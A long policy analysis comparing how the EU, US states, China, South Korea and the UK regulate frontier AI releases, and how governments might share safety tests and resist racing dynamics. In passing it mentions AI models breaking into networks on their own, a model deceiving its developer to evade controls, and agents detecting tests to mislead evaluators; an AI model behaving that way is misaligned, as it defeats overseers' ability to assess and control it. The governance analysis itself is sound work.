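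The Code makes staged release easier to supervise. Companies must run quick tests at "trigger points" during a model's life, and can define these points by the number or type of users. A company could therefore commit to a new test each time it widens access, and the AI Office could check whether it ran the tests. One of the Code's opening statements also recognises the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess.

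Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model, order safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The maximum for the company in the example would be about $60 million. The company doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, however, and the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical discussions the "first tool of choice".

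The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after that summer's break-ins by AI models, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would need staff who can defend it against a developer's engineers and lawyers. In July, the office's AI safety team had 38 people, although the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100.

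The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) found that the text under negotiation in May delayed rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models intact. Those powers took effect on schedule. The final law expanded the AI Office's role. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the office now generally supervises both and can inspect the company's premises, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

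### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The company in the example is well over both thresholds.

In California, the company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, by 1 March, a report on the new model that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outside testers were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that this report goes to the public, whereas the EU's goes to a regulator. About every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, which rules based on the release date don't cover.

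SB 53 doesn't name any test that a company must run, and it doesn't let the state block a release. The company has to explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous and how it uses outside assessors, and then follow its own framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the company's yearly revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that promises very little is therefore safer from penalties than one that promises a demanding test and skips it.

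The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach. Rules written too early may lock in bad methods, so California first collects evidence about the risks and about what companies do to reduce them. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but the evidence will be hard to compare if every company chooses its own tests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it will also apply to the March release. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments, signed in March 2026, that brought the law much closer to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%,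 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, but both states require a report within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York also prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

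This filing requirement resembles a licence, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to list only details such as the company's addresses, owners and contact people. The statement doesn't include test results, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. But the regulator can write rules that require more safety reporting.

Under both states' definitions, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model if it gives the model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it. If a developer gave a model to 20 partners in January to test its safeguards, it might not have to publish a report until March. If the partners were using the model to repair their own software, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the report would probably be due in January. A company could therefore postpone its report by describing an early commercial release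 as an evaluation.

The federal government may override both laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal state laws, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override them. The FRONTIER Act would replace the states' rules on transparency and incident reports, and SB 53 already yields to any federal law that preempts it. For now, the only federal review before release is voluntary, under Executive Order 14409.

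### China

China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, with no compute or revenue threshold. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, the provider must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can test the service, and the provider normally can't open it to the public until they accept the filing.

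The filing therefore works much like a licence. The company would have to begin the process months before 1 March, and might not be able to enter the market at all. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, and the regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. A worldwide release on one day would probably leave out China.

A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks the assessment should cover, in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

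These pass marks are more precise than anything in the EU's Code or the American state laws, and a provider can tell in advance whether it will meet them. But they mostly apply to what a model says. A model that could break into a hospital's network might pass easily if it avoided forbidden subjects and refused the questions it was supposed to refuse.

China may add rules about other dangers. In November 2026, its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If these standards cover training and internal use, they could require evidence closer to what the EU asks for. The announcement doesn't specify which tests the standards will contain or whether they will be compulsory.

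### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The company's model meets the compute threshold and probably the other conditions, though those are open to interpretation.

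If the Act covers the model, the company must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. The company also needs a representative in South Korea, because its revenue is above one trillion won (about $700 million). The law doesn't require a specific test for dangerous abilities, and the company doesn't need approval before release. The ministry can investigate violations and order the company to stop or correct them. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

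The United Kingdom has no compute threshold, and the company wouldn't have to file anything about the model's dangerous abilities. It could offer the model to the AI Security Institute for testing, as other developers do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the AI Security Institute received an early version of an Anthropic model. The AI Security Institute says it does not seek to mandate requirements, and it can't stop a release even if its tests go badly. Other British laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

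The voluntary British system has nevertheless produced some of the best public evidence about frontier models, including the tests on the Zero Energy network. The leaders of the Code's safety drafting group told the Commission to hire as the British institute does, by approaching experts directly, paying them far more than is usual in government and deciding quickly. The EU can compel a developer to open its model to inspection, but it has fewer testers than its advisers wanted. The UK has the staff to test models but depends on developers for access.

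### Models that fall between the thresholds

The company in the example is so large that the thresholds hardly matter. If a start-up with only $50 million in revenue trained the same model, its main duties in the EU would be the same. In California and New York, it would have to report incidents and publish basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. But it wouldn't have to write a safety framework or publish a risk assessment.

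Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a new company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the paperwork, but a company that can pay for 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP can afford to write a safety report. Spending on computing would be a better measure of whether a company can afford one.

Suppose an established company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU presumes this model has systemic risk, but California, New York and South Korea don't apply their frontier rules to it. If a better training method made it as good at hacking as the larger model, only the EU would ask for tests of that ability.

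The EU's lower threshold could instead cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability and giving companies a quick way to show that a model isn't at the frontier. The technology industry group CCIA also called the threshold outdated and complained that the proposed amendment didn't raise it, according to Euronews (2025).

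If the Commission raises the threshold, it will be notified of fewer efficient models that turn out to be dangerous. It could instead keep requiring developers to notify it at 10²⁵ FLOP, and use a quick test of dangerous abilities to decide which models need a full report.

### Wording, evidence and purpose

The table summarises the rules for the company's March release.

| | Covered? | What it files, and when | Tests | Who can stop it | Main purpose |
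|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks of knowing; under the Code, a framework two weeks before release and a report by release | State-of-the-art tests for four dangers | The Commission, but without approving it first | Preventing large-scale harm and protecting basic rights |
| California | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | A public framework; a public report by release | The company's choice | Nobody under SB 53 | Preventing catastrophes |
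| New York | Yes, with the same thresholds | As in California, plus a disclosure statement before operating | The company's choice | Nobody on safety grounds under the RAISE Act | Preventing catastrophes |
| China | Yes, if it opens a public service | A security assessment and filing before opening | Question banks with pass marks | The internet regulator, before or after opening | Controlling content, and protecting users |
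| South Korea | Probably, at 10²⁶ FLOP or more | Results of its risk management | The company's choice | The science ministry can order it to stop a violation | Preventing serious harm, and informing users |
| United Kingdom | No | Nothing | Voluntary tests by the AI Security Institute | Nobody on grounds of dangerous ability | Learning about severe risks |

Some of these differences are mostly in wording. California asks a company to describe how it "approaches" certain risks, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. One sufficiently detailed document would satisfy both states. A company can also meet both states' deadlines for incident reports by sending every report within 72 hours. METR has published a sample safety framework written to fit both the EU's Code and SB 53. Governments can easily remove such differences because none of them has to give up a protection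 it cares about. If they don't, a company can usually follow the stricter rule everywhere.

Differences in evidence are harder to remove. The EU's report contains most of what the company needs for its Californian summary, but the summary lacks the test methods and sample outputs that the EU wants. For both to ask for the same evidence, California would have to demand more from developers and hire people who could judge it, or the EU would have to accept less. A Chinese pass mark of 90% doesn't help either regulator decide whether the model can hack a hospital, so the company would need to run new tests.

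A law's purpose also determines which events developers must report. Suppose the model breaks into a small company in Lyon by itself and copies its customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is $2 million. Under the EU's Code, the developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In July 2026, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In California and New York, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the Lyon break-in. Those states require a report on a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed, and they define catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer would have to report the break-in if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in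 a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. Giving all three places the same deadline wouldn't change whether the developer had to report this break-in.

The rules also differ on the earlier example of a criminal group with little skill using the model to shut down a hospital's records system. The EU's Code covers this danger because it includes models that make serious cyberattacks much easier. The American state laws count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If the criminals direct each step, the attack may fall outside the definition, even if many patients die. California could change this definition without changing the law's basic purpose, but protecting people from another danger would be a substantive policy decision.

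Consumer protection leads to different requirements. In many situations, the EU and South Korea both require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A notice at the start of a chat helps a customer who might otherwise mistake the model for a person, but it does not protect a hospital from a cyberattack. A regulator concerned mainly with honest products could reasonably accept a model that a regulator concerned with cyberattacks would want to withdraw.

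Content rules are the hardest to reconcile because governments disagree about what people should be allowed to read. The same answer can pass one government's test and fail another's. If a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, Chinese regulators would not accept an accurate account of the killings. A refusal to answer could count against the model in the EU, whose Code lists freedom of expression and information among the interests companies should consider when looking for risks. The company could build a separate version for each market, but each test would then apply only to that market's version.

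## Ways to make one country's safety checks count in another

Regulators in different countries could use the same test result for a model's ability to hack, even if their governments never agree on what the model should say about Tiananmen Square. The ability to hack doesn't depend on a government's values. A model that can break into a hospital's network in Lyon can break into a similar one in Seoul.

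Governments can share safety checks in four main ways. They can test models using comparable methods, accept one another's results, adopt the same minimum requirements, or let an international body certify each country's whole regulatory system. The table lists these from least to most demanding.

| | What states give up | What developers gain | How others can find cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable test methods | Some freedom in how their testers work | Results that mean the same thing in several countries | Repeating the test |
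| Mutual recognition | Running every test themselves | One test instead of several | Reviewing the foreign testers' work and repeating a sample of it |
| Common minimum requirements | The freedom to ask for less | Similar paperwork everywhere, and no rivals with laxer rules | Comparing laws, and what the same developer files in each country |
| Certified jurisdictions | The final say on whether their own rules are good enough | Access to every member's market | International audits of national regulators |

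### Comparable tests

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries. A tester in Tokyo who lets it try once will probably report that it failed. A tester in London who lets it try ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. Both testers are honest, but someone who reads only their conclusions might think they had tested different models.

A network of government testing institutes has worked on this problem since November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

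The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide for testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It recommends that testers always score answers in the same way. They may need to adapt the instructions to each model to find out the most it can do, and the guide recommends that they record every change.

The members have also jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. A government whose citizens speak Kiswahili or Telugu therefore learns less from a test in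 English than an American regulator does.

A harder exercise involved AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested two agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. On average, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. Two other AI models graded the same work and disagreed with human graders in 15–41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. Two countries that used different graders could easily reach different conclusions about the same agent.

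The Canadian team found that even a good safety score can be misleading. The agents often left harmful tasks unfinished in Farsi, but mainly because they used the tools badly. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in the language.

British, Australian and EU testers also gave two open-weight models the same hacking tasks with the same basic settings. They found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A better model could probably have worked around these faults. But they may have made both models look less capable than they were, and a government that received only the final scores wouldn't have known this.

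Every member of the network except the United States took part in both exercises, although the hacking test used software from the American testing centre. NIST (2026), the centre's parent agency, promised that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The network's guide leaves out much of what is needed for a release decision, including tests of safeguards, how to interpret results, and the special problems of testing agents. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They haven't settled how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, as AISI acknowledged earlier in the year.

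Two governments with comparable tests can agree that a model broke into a network in three of ten attempts and still disagree about whether to allow its release.

### Mutual recognition and the Boeing 737 MAX

Suppose six governments each want 30 days to test a new model. If they take turns, they need 180 days, and by then the developer may have built a better model. If they all test at once, the developer has to support six teams and give each of them a version without safeguards. With mutual recognition, one team tests the model and the other five governments use that team's report.

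Microsoft proposes that governments recognise credible assessments from other countries "where requirements and methods are equivalent". They would first agree on how to specify a test, what counts as good evidence and what qualifications a tester needs, and would run joint exercises. Governments could then share evidence but still make their own decisions. For example, the European Commission could accept a British test result and still restrict the model.

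When governments accept one another's safety checks, each has a reason to examine how carefully the others work. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, which makers of electrical equipment already use. Testing bodies review one another, and countries are not allowed to repeat their tests. For AI, some repetition would be useful. If a lenient institute passed five dangerous models in a year and the other members retested one in five of all models at random, they would have about a 67% chance of retesting at least one of the dangerous ones.

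Aviation authorities have relied on one another's safety checks for decades. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new Boeing aircraft, European regulators usually examine selected parts of the design themselves and accept the American findings on the rest. The FAA does much the same for Airbus. The FAA and European regulators both cleared the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. False readings from this sensor contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the EU followed a day later. The FAA initially defended the plane's safety and grounded it only the day after that.

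An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without fully explaining the change, and Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the FAA. European regulators who thought they were relying on the FAA had therefore also been relying on Boeing.

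The European agency then did its own review and test flights of the repaired design. It cleared the plane in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, and China waited until that December. Recognizing another country's checks had saved years of duplicated work, but once trust in those checks failed, it took a long time to restore.

A government that accepts a foreign report on an AI model should know who ran each test. If the developer did most of the work, the foreign regulator's approval adds little assurance. The government should also keep the power to act alone. Europe and China could ground the Boeing 737 MAX quickly because they hadn't given up that power when they accepted the American certificate. California and the UK currently have no comparable power over a dangerous AI model, so relying on someone else's tests would be riskier for them.

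### Common minimum requirements and the drug regulators

Drug regulators have agreed on much of the evidence they ask for, but each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. In 1990, regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Companies had been repeating animal studies and trials because each regulator wanted slightly different ones. Experts from the regulators and the companies draft each ICH guideline. The regulators then consult the public at home, adopt a final text, and each put it into effect under their own law.

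Some of these guidelines are specific. One from 1994 covers drugs for long-term use against diseases that aren't life-threatening. It calls for safety data from about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and at least 100 treated for a year. Another gives companies seven days to report an unexpected reaction in a trial if it is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious ones. In 2000 the members agreed on a common format for applications, so a company can now send much the same file to all three regulators.

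Regulators can still disagree about what the same file shows. In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it reduced protein deposits in patients' brains. Six months later, the European Medicines Agency's experts recommended refusing it, and Japanese authorities asked for more data.

This arrangement would suit AI well because governments that disagree about how much risk to accept still need much of the same information about a model before they decide. Incident reporting would be a good place to start. The EU, New York and California set different deadlines, but they could adopt a shared form and deadline with little difficulty.

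Common requirements would also protect a careful country from being undercut. If every member requires a test for hacking ability, a developer can't avoid the test by moving to another member. The requirements would have to be a minimum, so that a more cautious government could require more.

But the ICH took ten years to agree on a common application, which is too slow for AI models that may be out of date in ten months. Governments could fix the contents of a report in a lasting agreement and let technical experts change the list of tests every few months. The experts should include people from AI companies, who know the models best, but governments should have the final vote, because companies would benefit from easy tests.

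### What governments have promised

By December 2026, groups of governments had called for common requirements for frontier models but hadn't written them. On 22 September, the Dutch government published the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" from the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. The leaders called for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

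On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The official text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments signed the call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

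The signatories committed to three things:

- **Evaluation:** They will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will also publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format and build a public collection of test results and tools.
- **Responsibility:** Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and will have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.
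- **Warnings:** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers secure channels.

Some of the declaration's wording is loose. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories recognise the value of using the same categories for incidents and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French group CeSIA complained it lacks teeth.

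The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The agreement therefore covers some of the most important developers but neither of the governments with the most power over frontier models. It is a diplomatic statement, not a treaty, and sets no penalties. A signatory that breaks its promises risks little more than embarrassment, though developers must still follow laws such as the EU's AI Act.

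The declaration is still useful as a list of things to check. By late 2027, anyone should be able to see whether the signatories have published results in a common format. OpenAI and Anthropic could also show outside assessors that their shutdown systems work. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), some officials in Brussels want to go further and are looking to a global deal on AI after the American midterm elections.

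### Certifying whole jurisdictions

A common requirement doesn't help much if a country passes it into law but never enforces it. Trager and colleagues therefore propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or models. They base it partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how well each country oversees aviation. The agency can't punish anyone, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards. China and the EU have similar policies.

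Under the plan for AI, leading AI countries would first set up national regulators and rules, and help other countries build similar agencies. The countries would then agree on minimum standards, perhaps starting as a small group that others could join later. For example, a country might have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train very large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

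The new organisation would examine each country's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them. National regulators would still deal with developers, so a country with leading AI companies would have less reason to fear foreign inspectors stealing their secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

Members would then restrict trade with countries that fail certification. They would refuse AI products if any part of the supply chain used AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling advanced chips to that country. If a carmaker bought a voice assistant from a developer in an uncertified country, members could refuse to import its cars until it switched suppliers. The carmaker would have a reason to switch or to press for better regulation.

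Trager and colleagues propose making these restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and each member would prefer to leave it to the others. If every member had already written the restrictions into its own law, they would apply automatically, and it would take political effort to stop them. But this requirement also makes the agreement harder to start, and if a country with a large market left, others might follow.

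Members would have to identify the AI in a product, which is much harder than identifying an airline's home country. A supplier could run an uncertified model on a server abroad and sell only its answers. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise and monitor national rules and help countries share the benefits of AI. Belfield describes five phases: government institutes test frontier models, build a network, agree on safeguards at international summits, begin to monitor compliance, and try out inspections of data centres. By December 2026 the first two phases had largely happened, and the Paris Call was a small step towards the third.

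The main difference is that Trager and colleagues' international organisation would mostly audit regulators, while Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres, at first remotely. If a government passed good laws but secretly let its favourite developer ignore them, an auditor who read the laws and interviewed officials could miss this, but an inspector might notice thousands of chips running an unreported training job. Belfield's design is therefore better at finding cheating, but governments would have to let foreigners much closer to their companies' secrets.

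Belfield also relies more on chips than on trade in general. Under a companion agreement, only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. Few companies can make them, so the supply is easier to control. But Belfield accepts that the case for controlling chips weakens if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less computing power. A country that makes its own chips would also lose less if it were denied imports. Trager and colleagues' import rule could still put pressure on such a country if it wanted to sell AI products abroad.

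Neither organisation exists. Both would need governments to trust international staff with decisions that governments don't yet trust each other to make, so comparable tests and a common file are more realistic first steps.

### Which stage to share first

Outside testing is the easiest stage of an AI release for countries to share, because by then the developer already expects to show the model to outsiders and can still change the model's safeguards. Internal deployment is harder to share, because foreign testers would need access to the developer's code and staff, and the developer's home government might object.

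Several institutes could therefore test a model together while trusted partners are using it, before its general release. Even a 13-day preview like GPT-5.6's might be long enough, because the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. British testers could try to get the model to break into their simulated networks while Singaporean and Kenyan testers tried its safeguards in other languages. They would share the results, and each government would make its own decision.

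A joint test would need a developer willing to give several governments access, secure places to run the model, and an agreement on what the institutes may tell one another. It wouldn't need a treaty. The institutes could publish general results but keep the details of a successful attack secret, much as the Canadian institute recommends for dangerous test data. If the United States took part, the test could run during its 30-day review, although the current American process has no published rule for this.

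### A common trigger for holding or withdrawing a model

Governments could also agree in advance which results should stop a release. These results have to be specific enough for everyone to recognise, such as "the model, with its safeguards on, breaks into the shared test network in at least three of ten attempts". A criterion like "the model is dangerous" would leave each government to decide for itself whether it had been met.

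They also have to decide how many institutes must agree. Suppose three institutes test a model, and each has an 80% chance of flagging it if it is dangerous and a 5% chance of flagging it if it is safe. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm is enough | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 89.6% | 0.7% |

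One institute's warning should be enough to start a short hold before general release, because the hold does limited damage if the warning is wrong. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and companies already depend on does more damage, so two institutes should normally have to agree to it. If people are in immediate danger, the developer shouldn't wait for the second institute to agree before withdrawing the model.

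The three institutes' errors won't be fully independent. If they all use the same test, a model that detects it can mislead all three, and a fault in the test environment will affect every result. In the joint exercise on agents, some agents already seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. Governments should therefore standardise how they report results and use at least one shared test, but let each institute add its own.

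After release, a trigger has to rely on incidents, but governments currently define these differently. Microsoft wants countries to agree on incident categories and report contents, name national contact points, and practise together for severe cases. Contact points matter because a model can be misused in one country, run on servers in a second and belong to a developer in a third.

Someone must also have the power to act on the alarm, and California and the UK currently lack that power. Until their laws change, the developer would have to promise to act, for example in the contract that gives the institutes access. The promise should cover the narrowest measure that works, such as blocking cybersecurity requests in every country within an hour.

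Governments would also need to agree on what ends a hold, such as having a different institute repeat the failed test. They may not all accept the result. After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators around the world grounded the plane within days but let it fly again at very different times.

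## Why common requirements are hard to reach

Governments fear that if they restrict frontier models, a rival country that does not will gain a military advantage. Companies similarly fear losing customers to competitors. Both can therefore want stricter rules for everyone and still refuse to adopt them first. Regulators who grounded the Boeing 737 MAX did not have to worry that a rival country would gain a military advantage by continuing to fly it.

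### When holding back is rational

Suppose two countries each have a new model ready. If both hold their models back for more testing, each gets a payoff of 4. If both release, each gets 2, because accidents and misuse are more likely. If only one releases, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A government's best choice depends on p, the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, while releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding back is rational only if p is at least 2/3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

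If the payoff from releasing alone were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Releasing would be worth 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from holding back for every possible p. Even a government certain that its rival would hold back would do better by releasing, so reassurance would not help.

A government that races only because it fears falling behind would stop if it trusted its rival to stop, as in a stag hunt. But a government that wants the lead for its own sake would keep racing even with that trust, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

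### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals can neglect safety even though a disaster would hurt them all. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

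A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, how much a team minds losing to another. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = µ/(en),

or full safety if µ is at least en. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A higher µ means more safety, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

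Surprisingly, information makes disaster more likely. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second team. If the lead is Δ, the leader can afford a safety level of only Δ/e before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake it by taking more risk. A leader that is barely ahead therefore gives up nearly all its safety. With µ at 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

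| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

This finding is a problem for anyone who wants countries to share test results, since countries would learn from the scores how close their rivals are. But it depends partly on the assumption that the country with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that a lead only makes winning more likely. In this version, public information is less dangerous than private information unless a small lead almost decides the race. Countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, but they cut safety drastically if they learn they are close.

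Uncertainty about a rival's progress can also start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Rivals could limit the danger by telling each other whether a model passed a test without sharing its score, which would reveal more.

Both models also assume a single race with one winner, but in 2026 a leading AI model often stayed ahead for only weeks or months. A developer that loses one round can win the next, so it has less reason to risk everything on one release.

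### Changing the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, reply that developers can escape such a race if someone changes their payoffs or their beliefs about each other. Let a be the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff from cooperating alone, c the payoff from defecting alone and d the payoff when both defect. Cooperation is rational if

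p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely when p, a or b rises, or when c or d falls. In the stag hunt above, raising a or b by one point, or lowering c or d by one point, reduces the required p from 2/3 to 1/2. Allies could raise b by sharing their own models with a country that waited, and lower c by closing their markets to models released without testing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 2 for releasing alone would turn the game back into a stag hunt.

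Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. This works for companies within a country, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so the two countries would have to penalise each other, for instance through trade.

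They at least deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can retaliate later. But retaliation works only if both sides can recognise a breach, and Askell and colleagues warn that an unclear agreement may leave no clear difference between keeping it and breaking it.

An experiment suggests how quickly restraint can break down. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired players who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

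The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make players more careful, but players took about as many risks at 90% as at 60%. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. This evidence is weaker because the researchers hadn't predicted these patterns. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone. But if governments react in the same way, one visible breach could restart a race, so an agreement needs a quick way to tell a breach from a misunderstanding.

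### What developers say about slowing down

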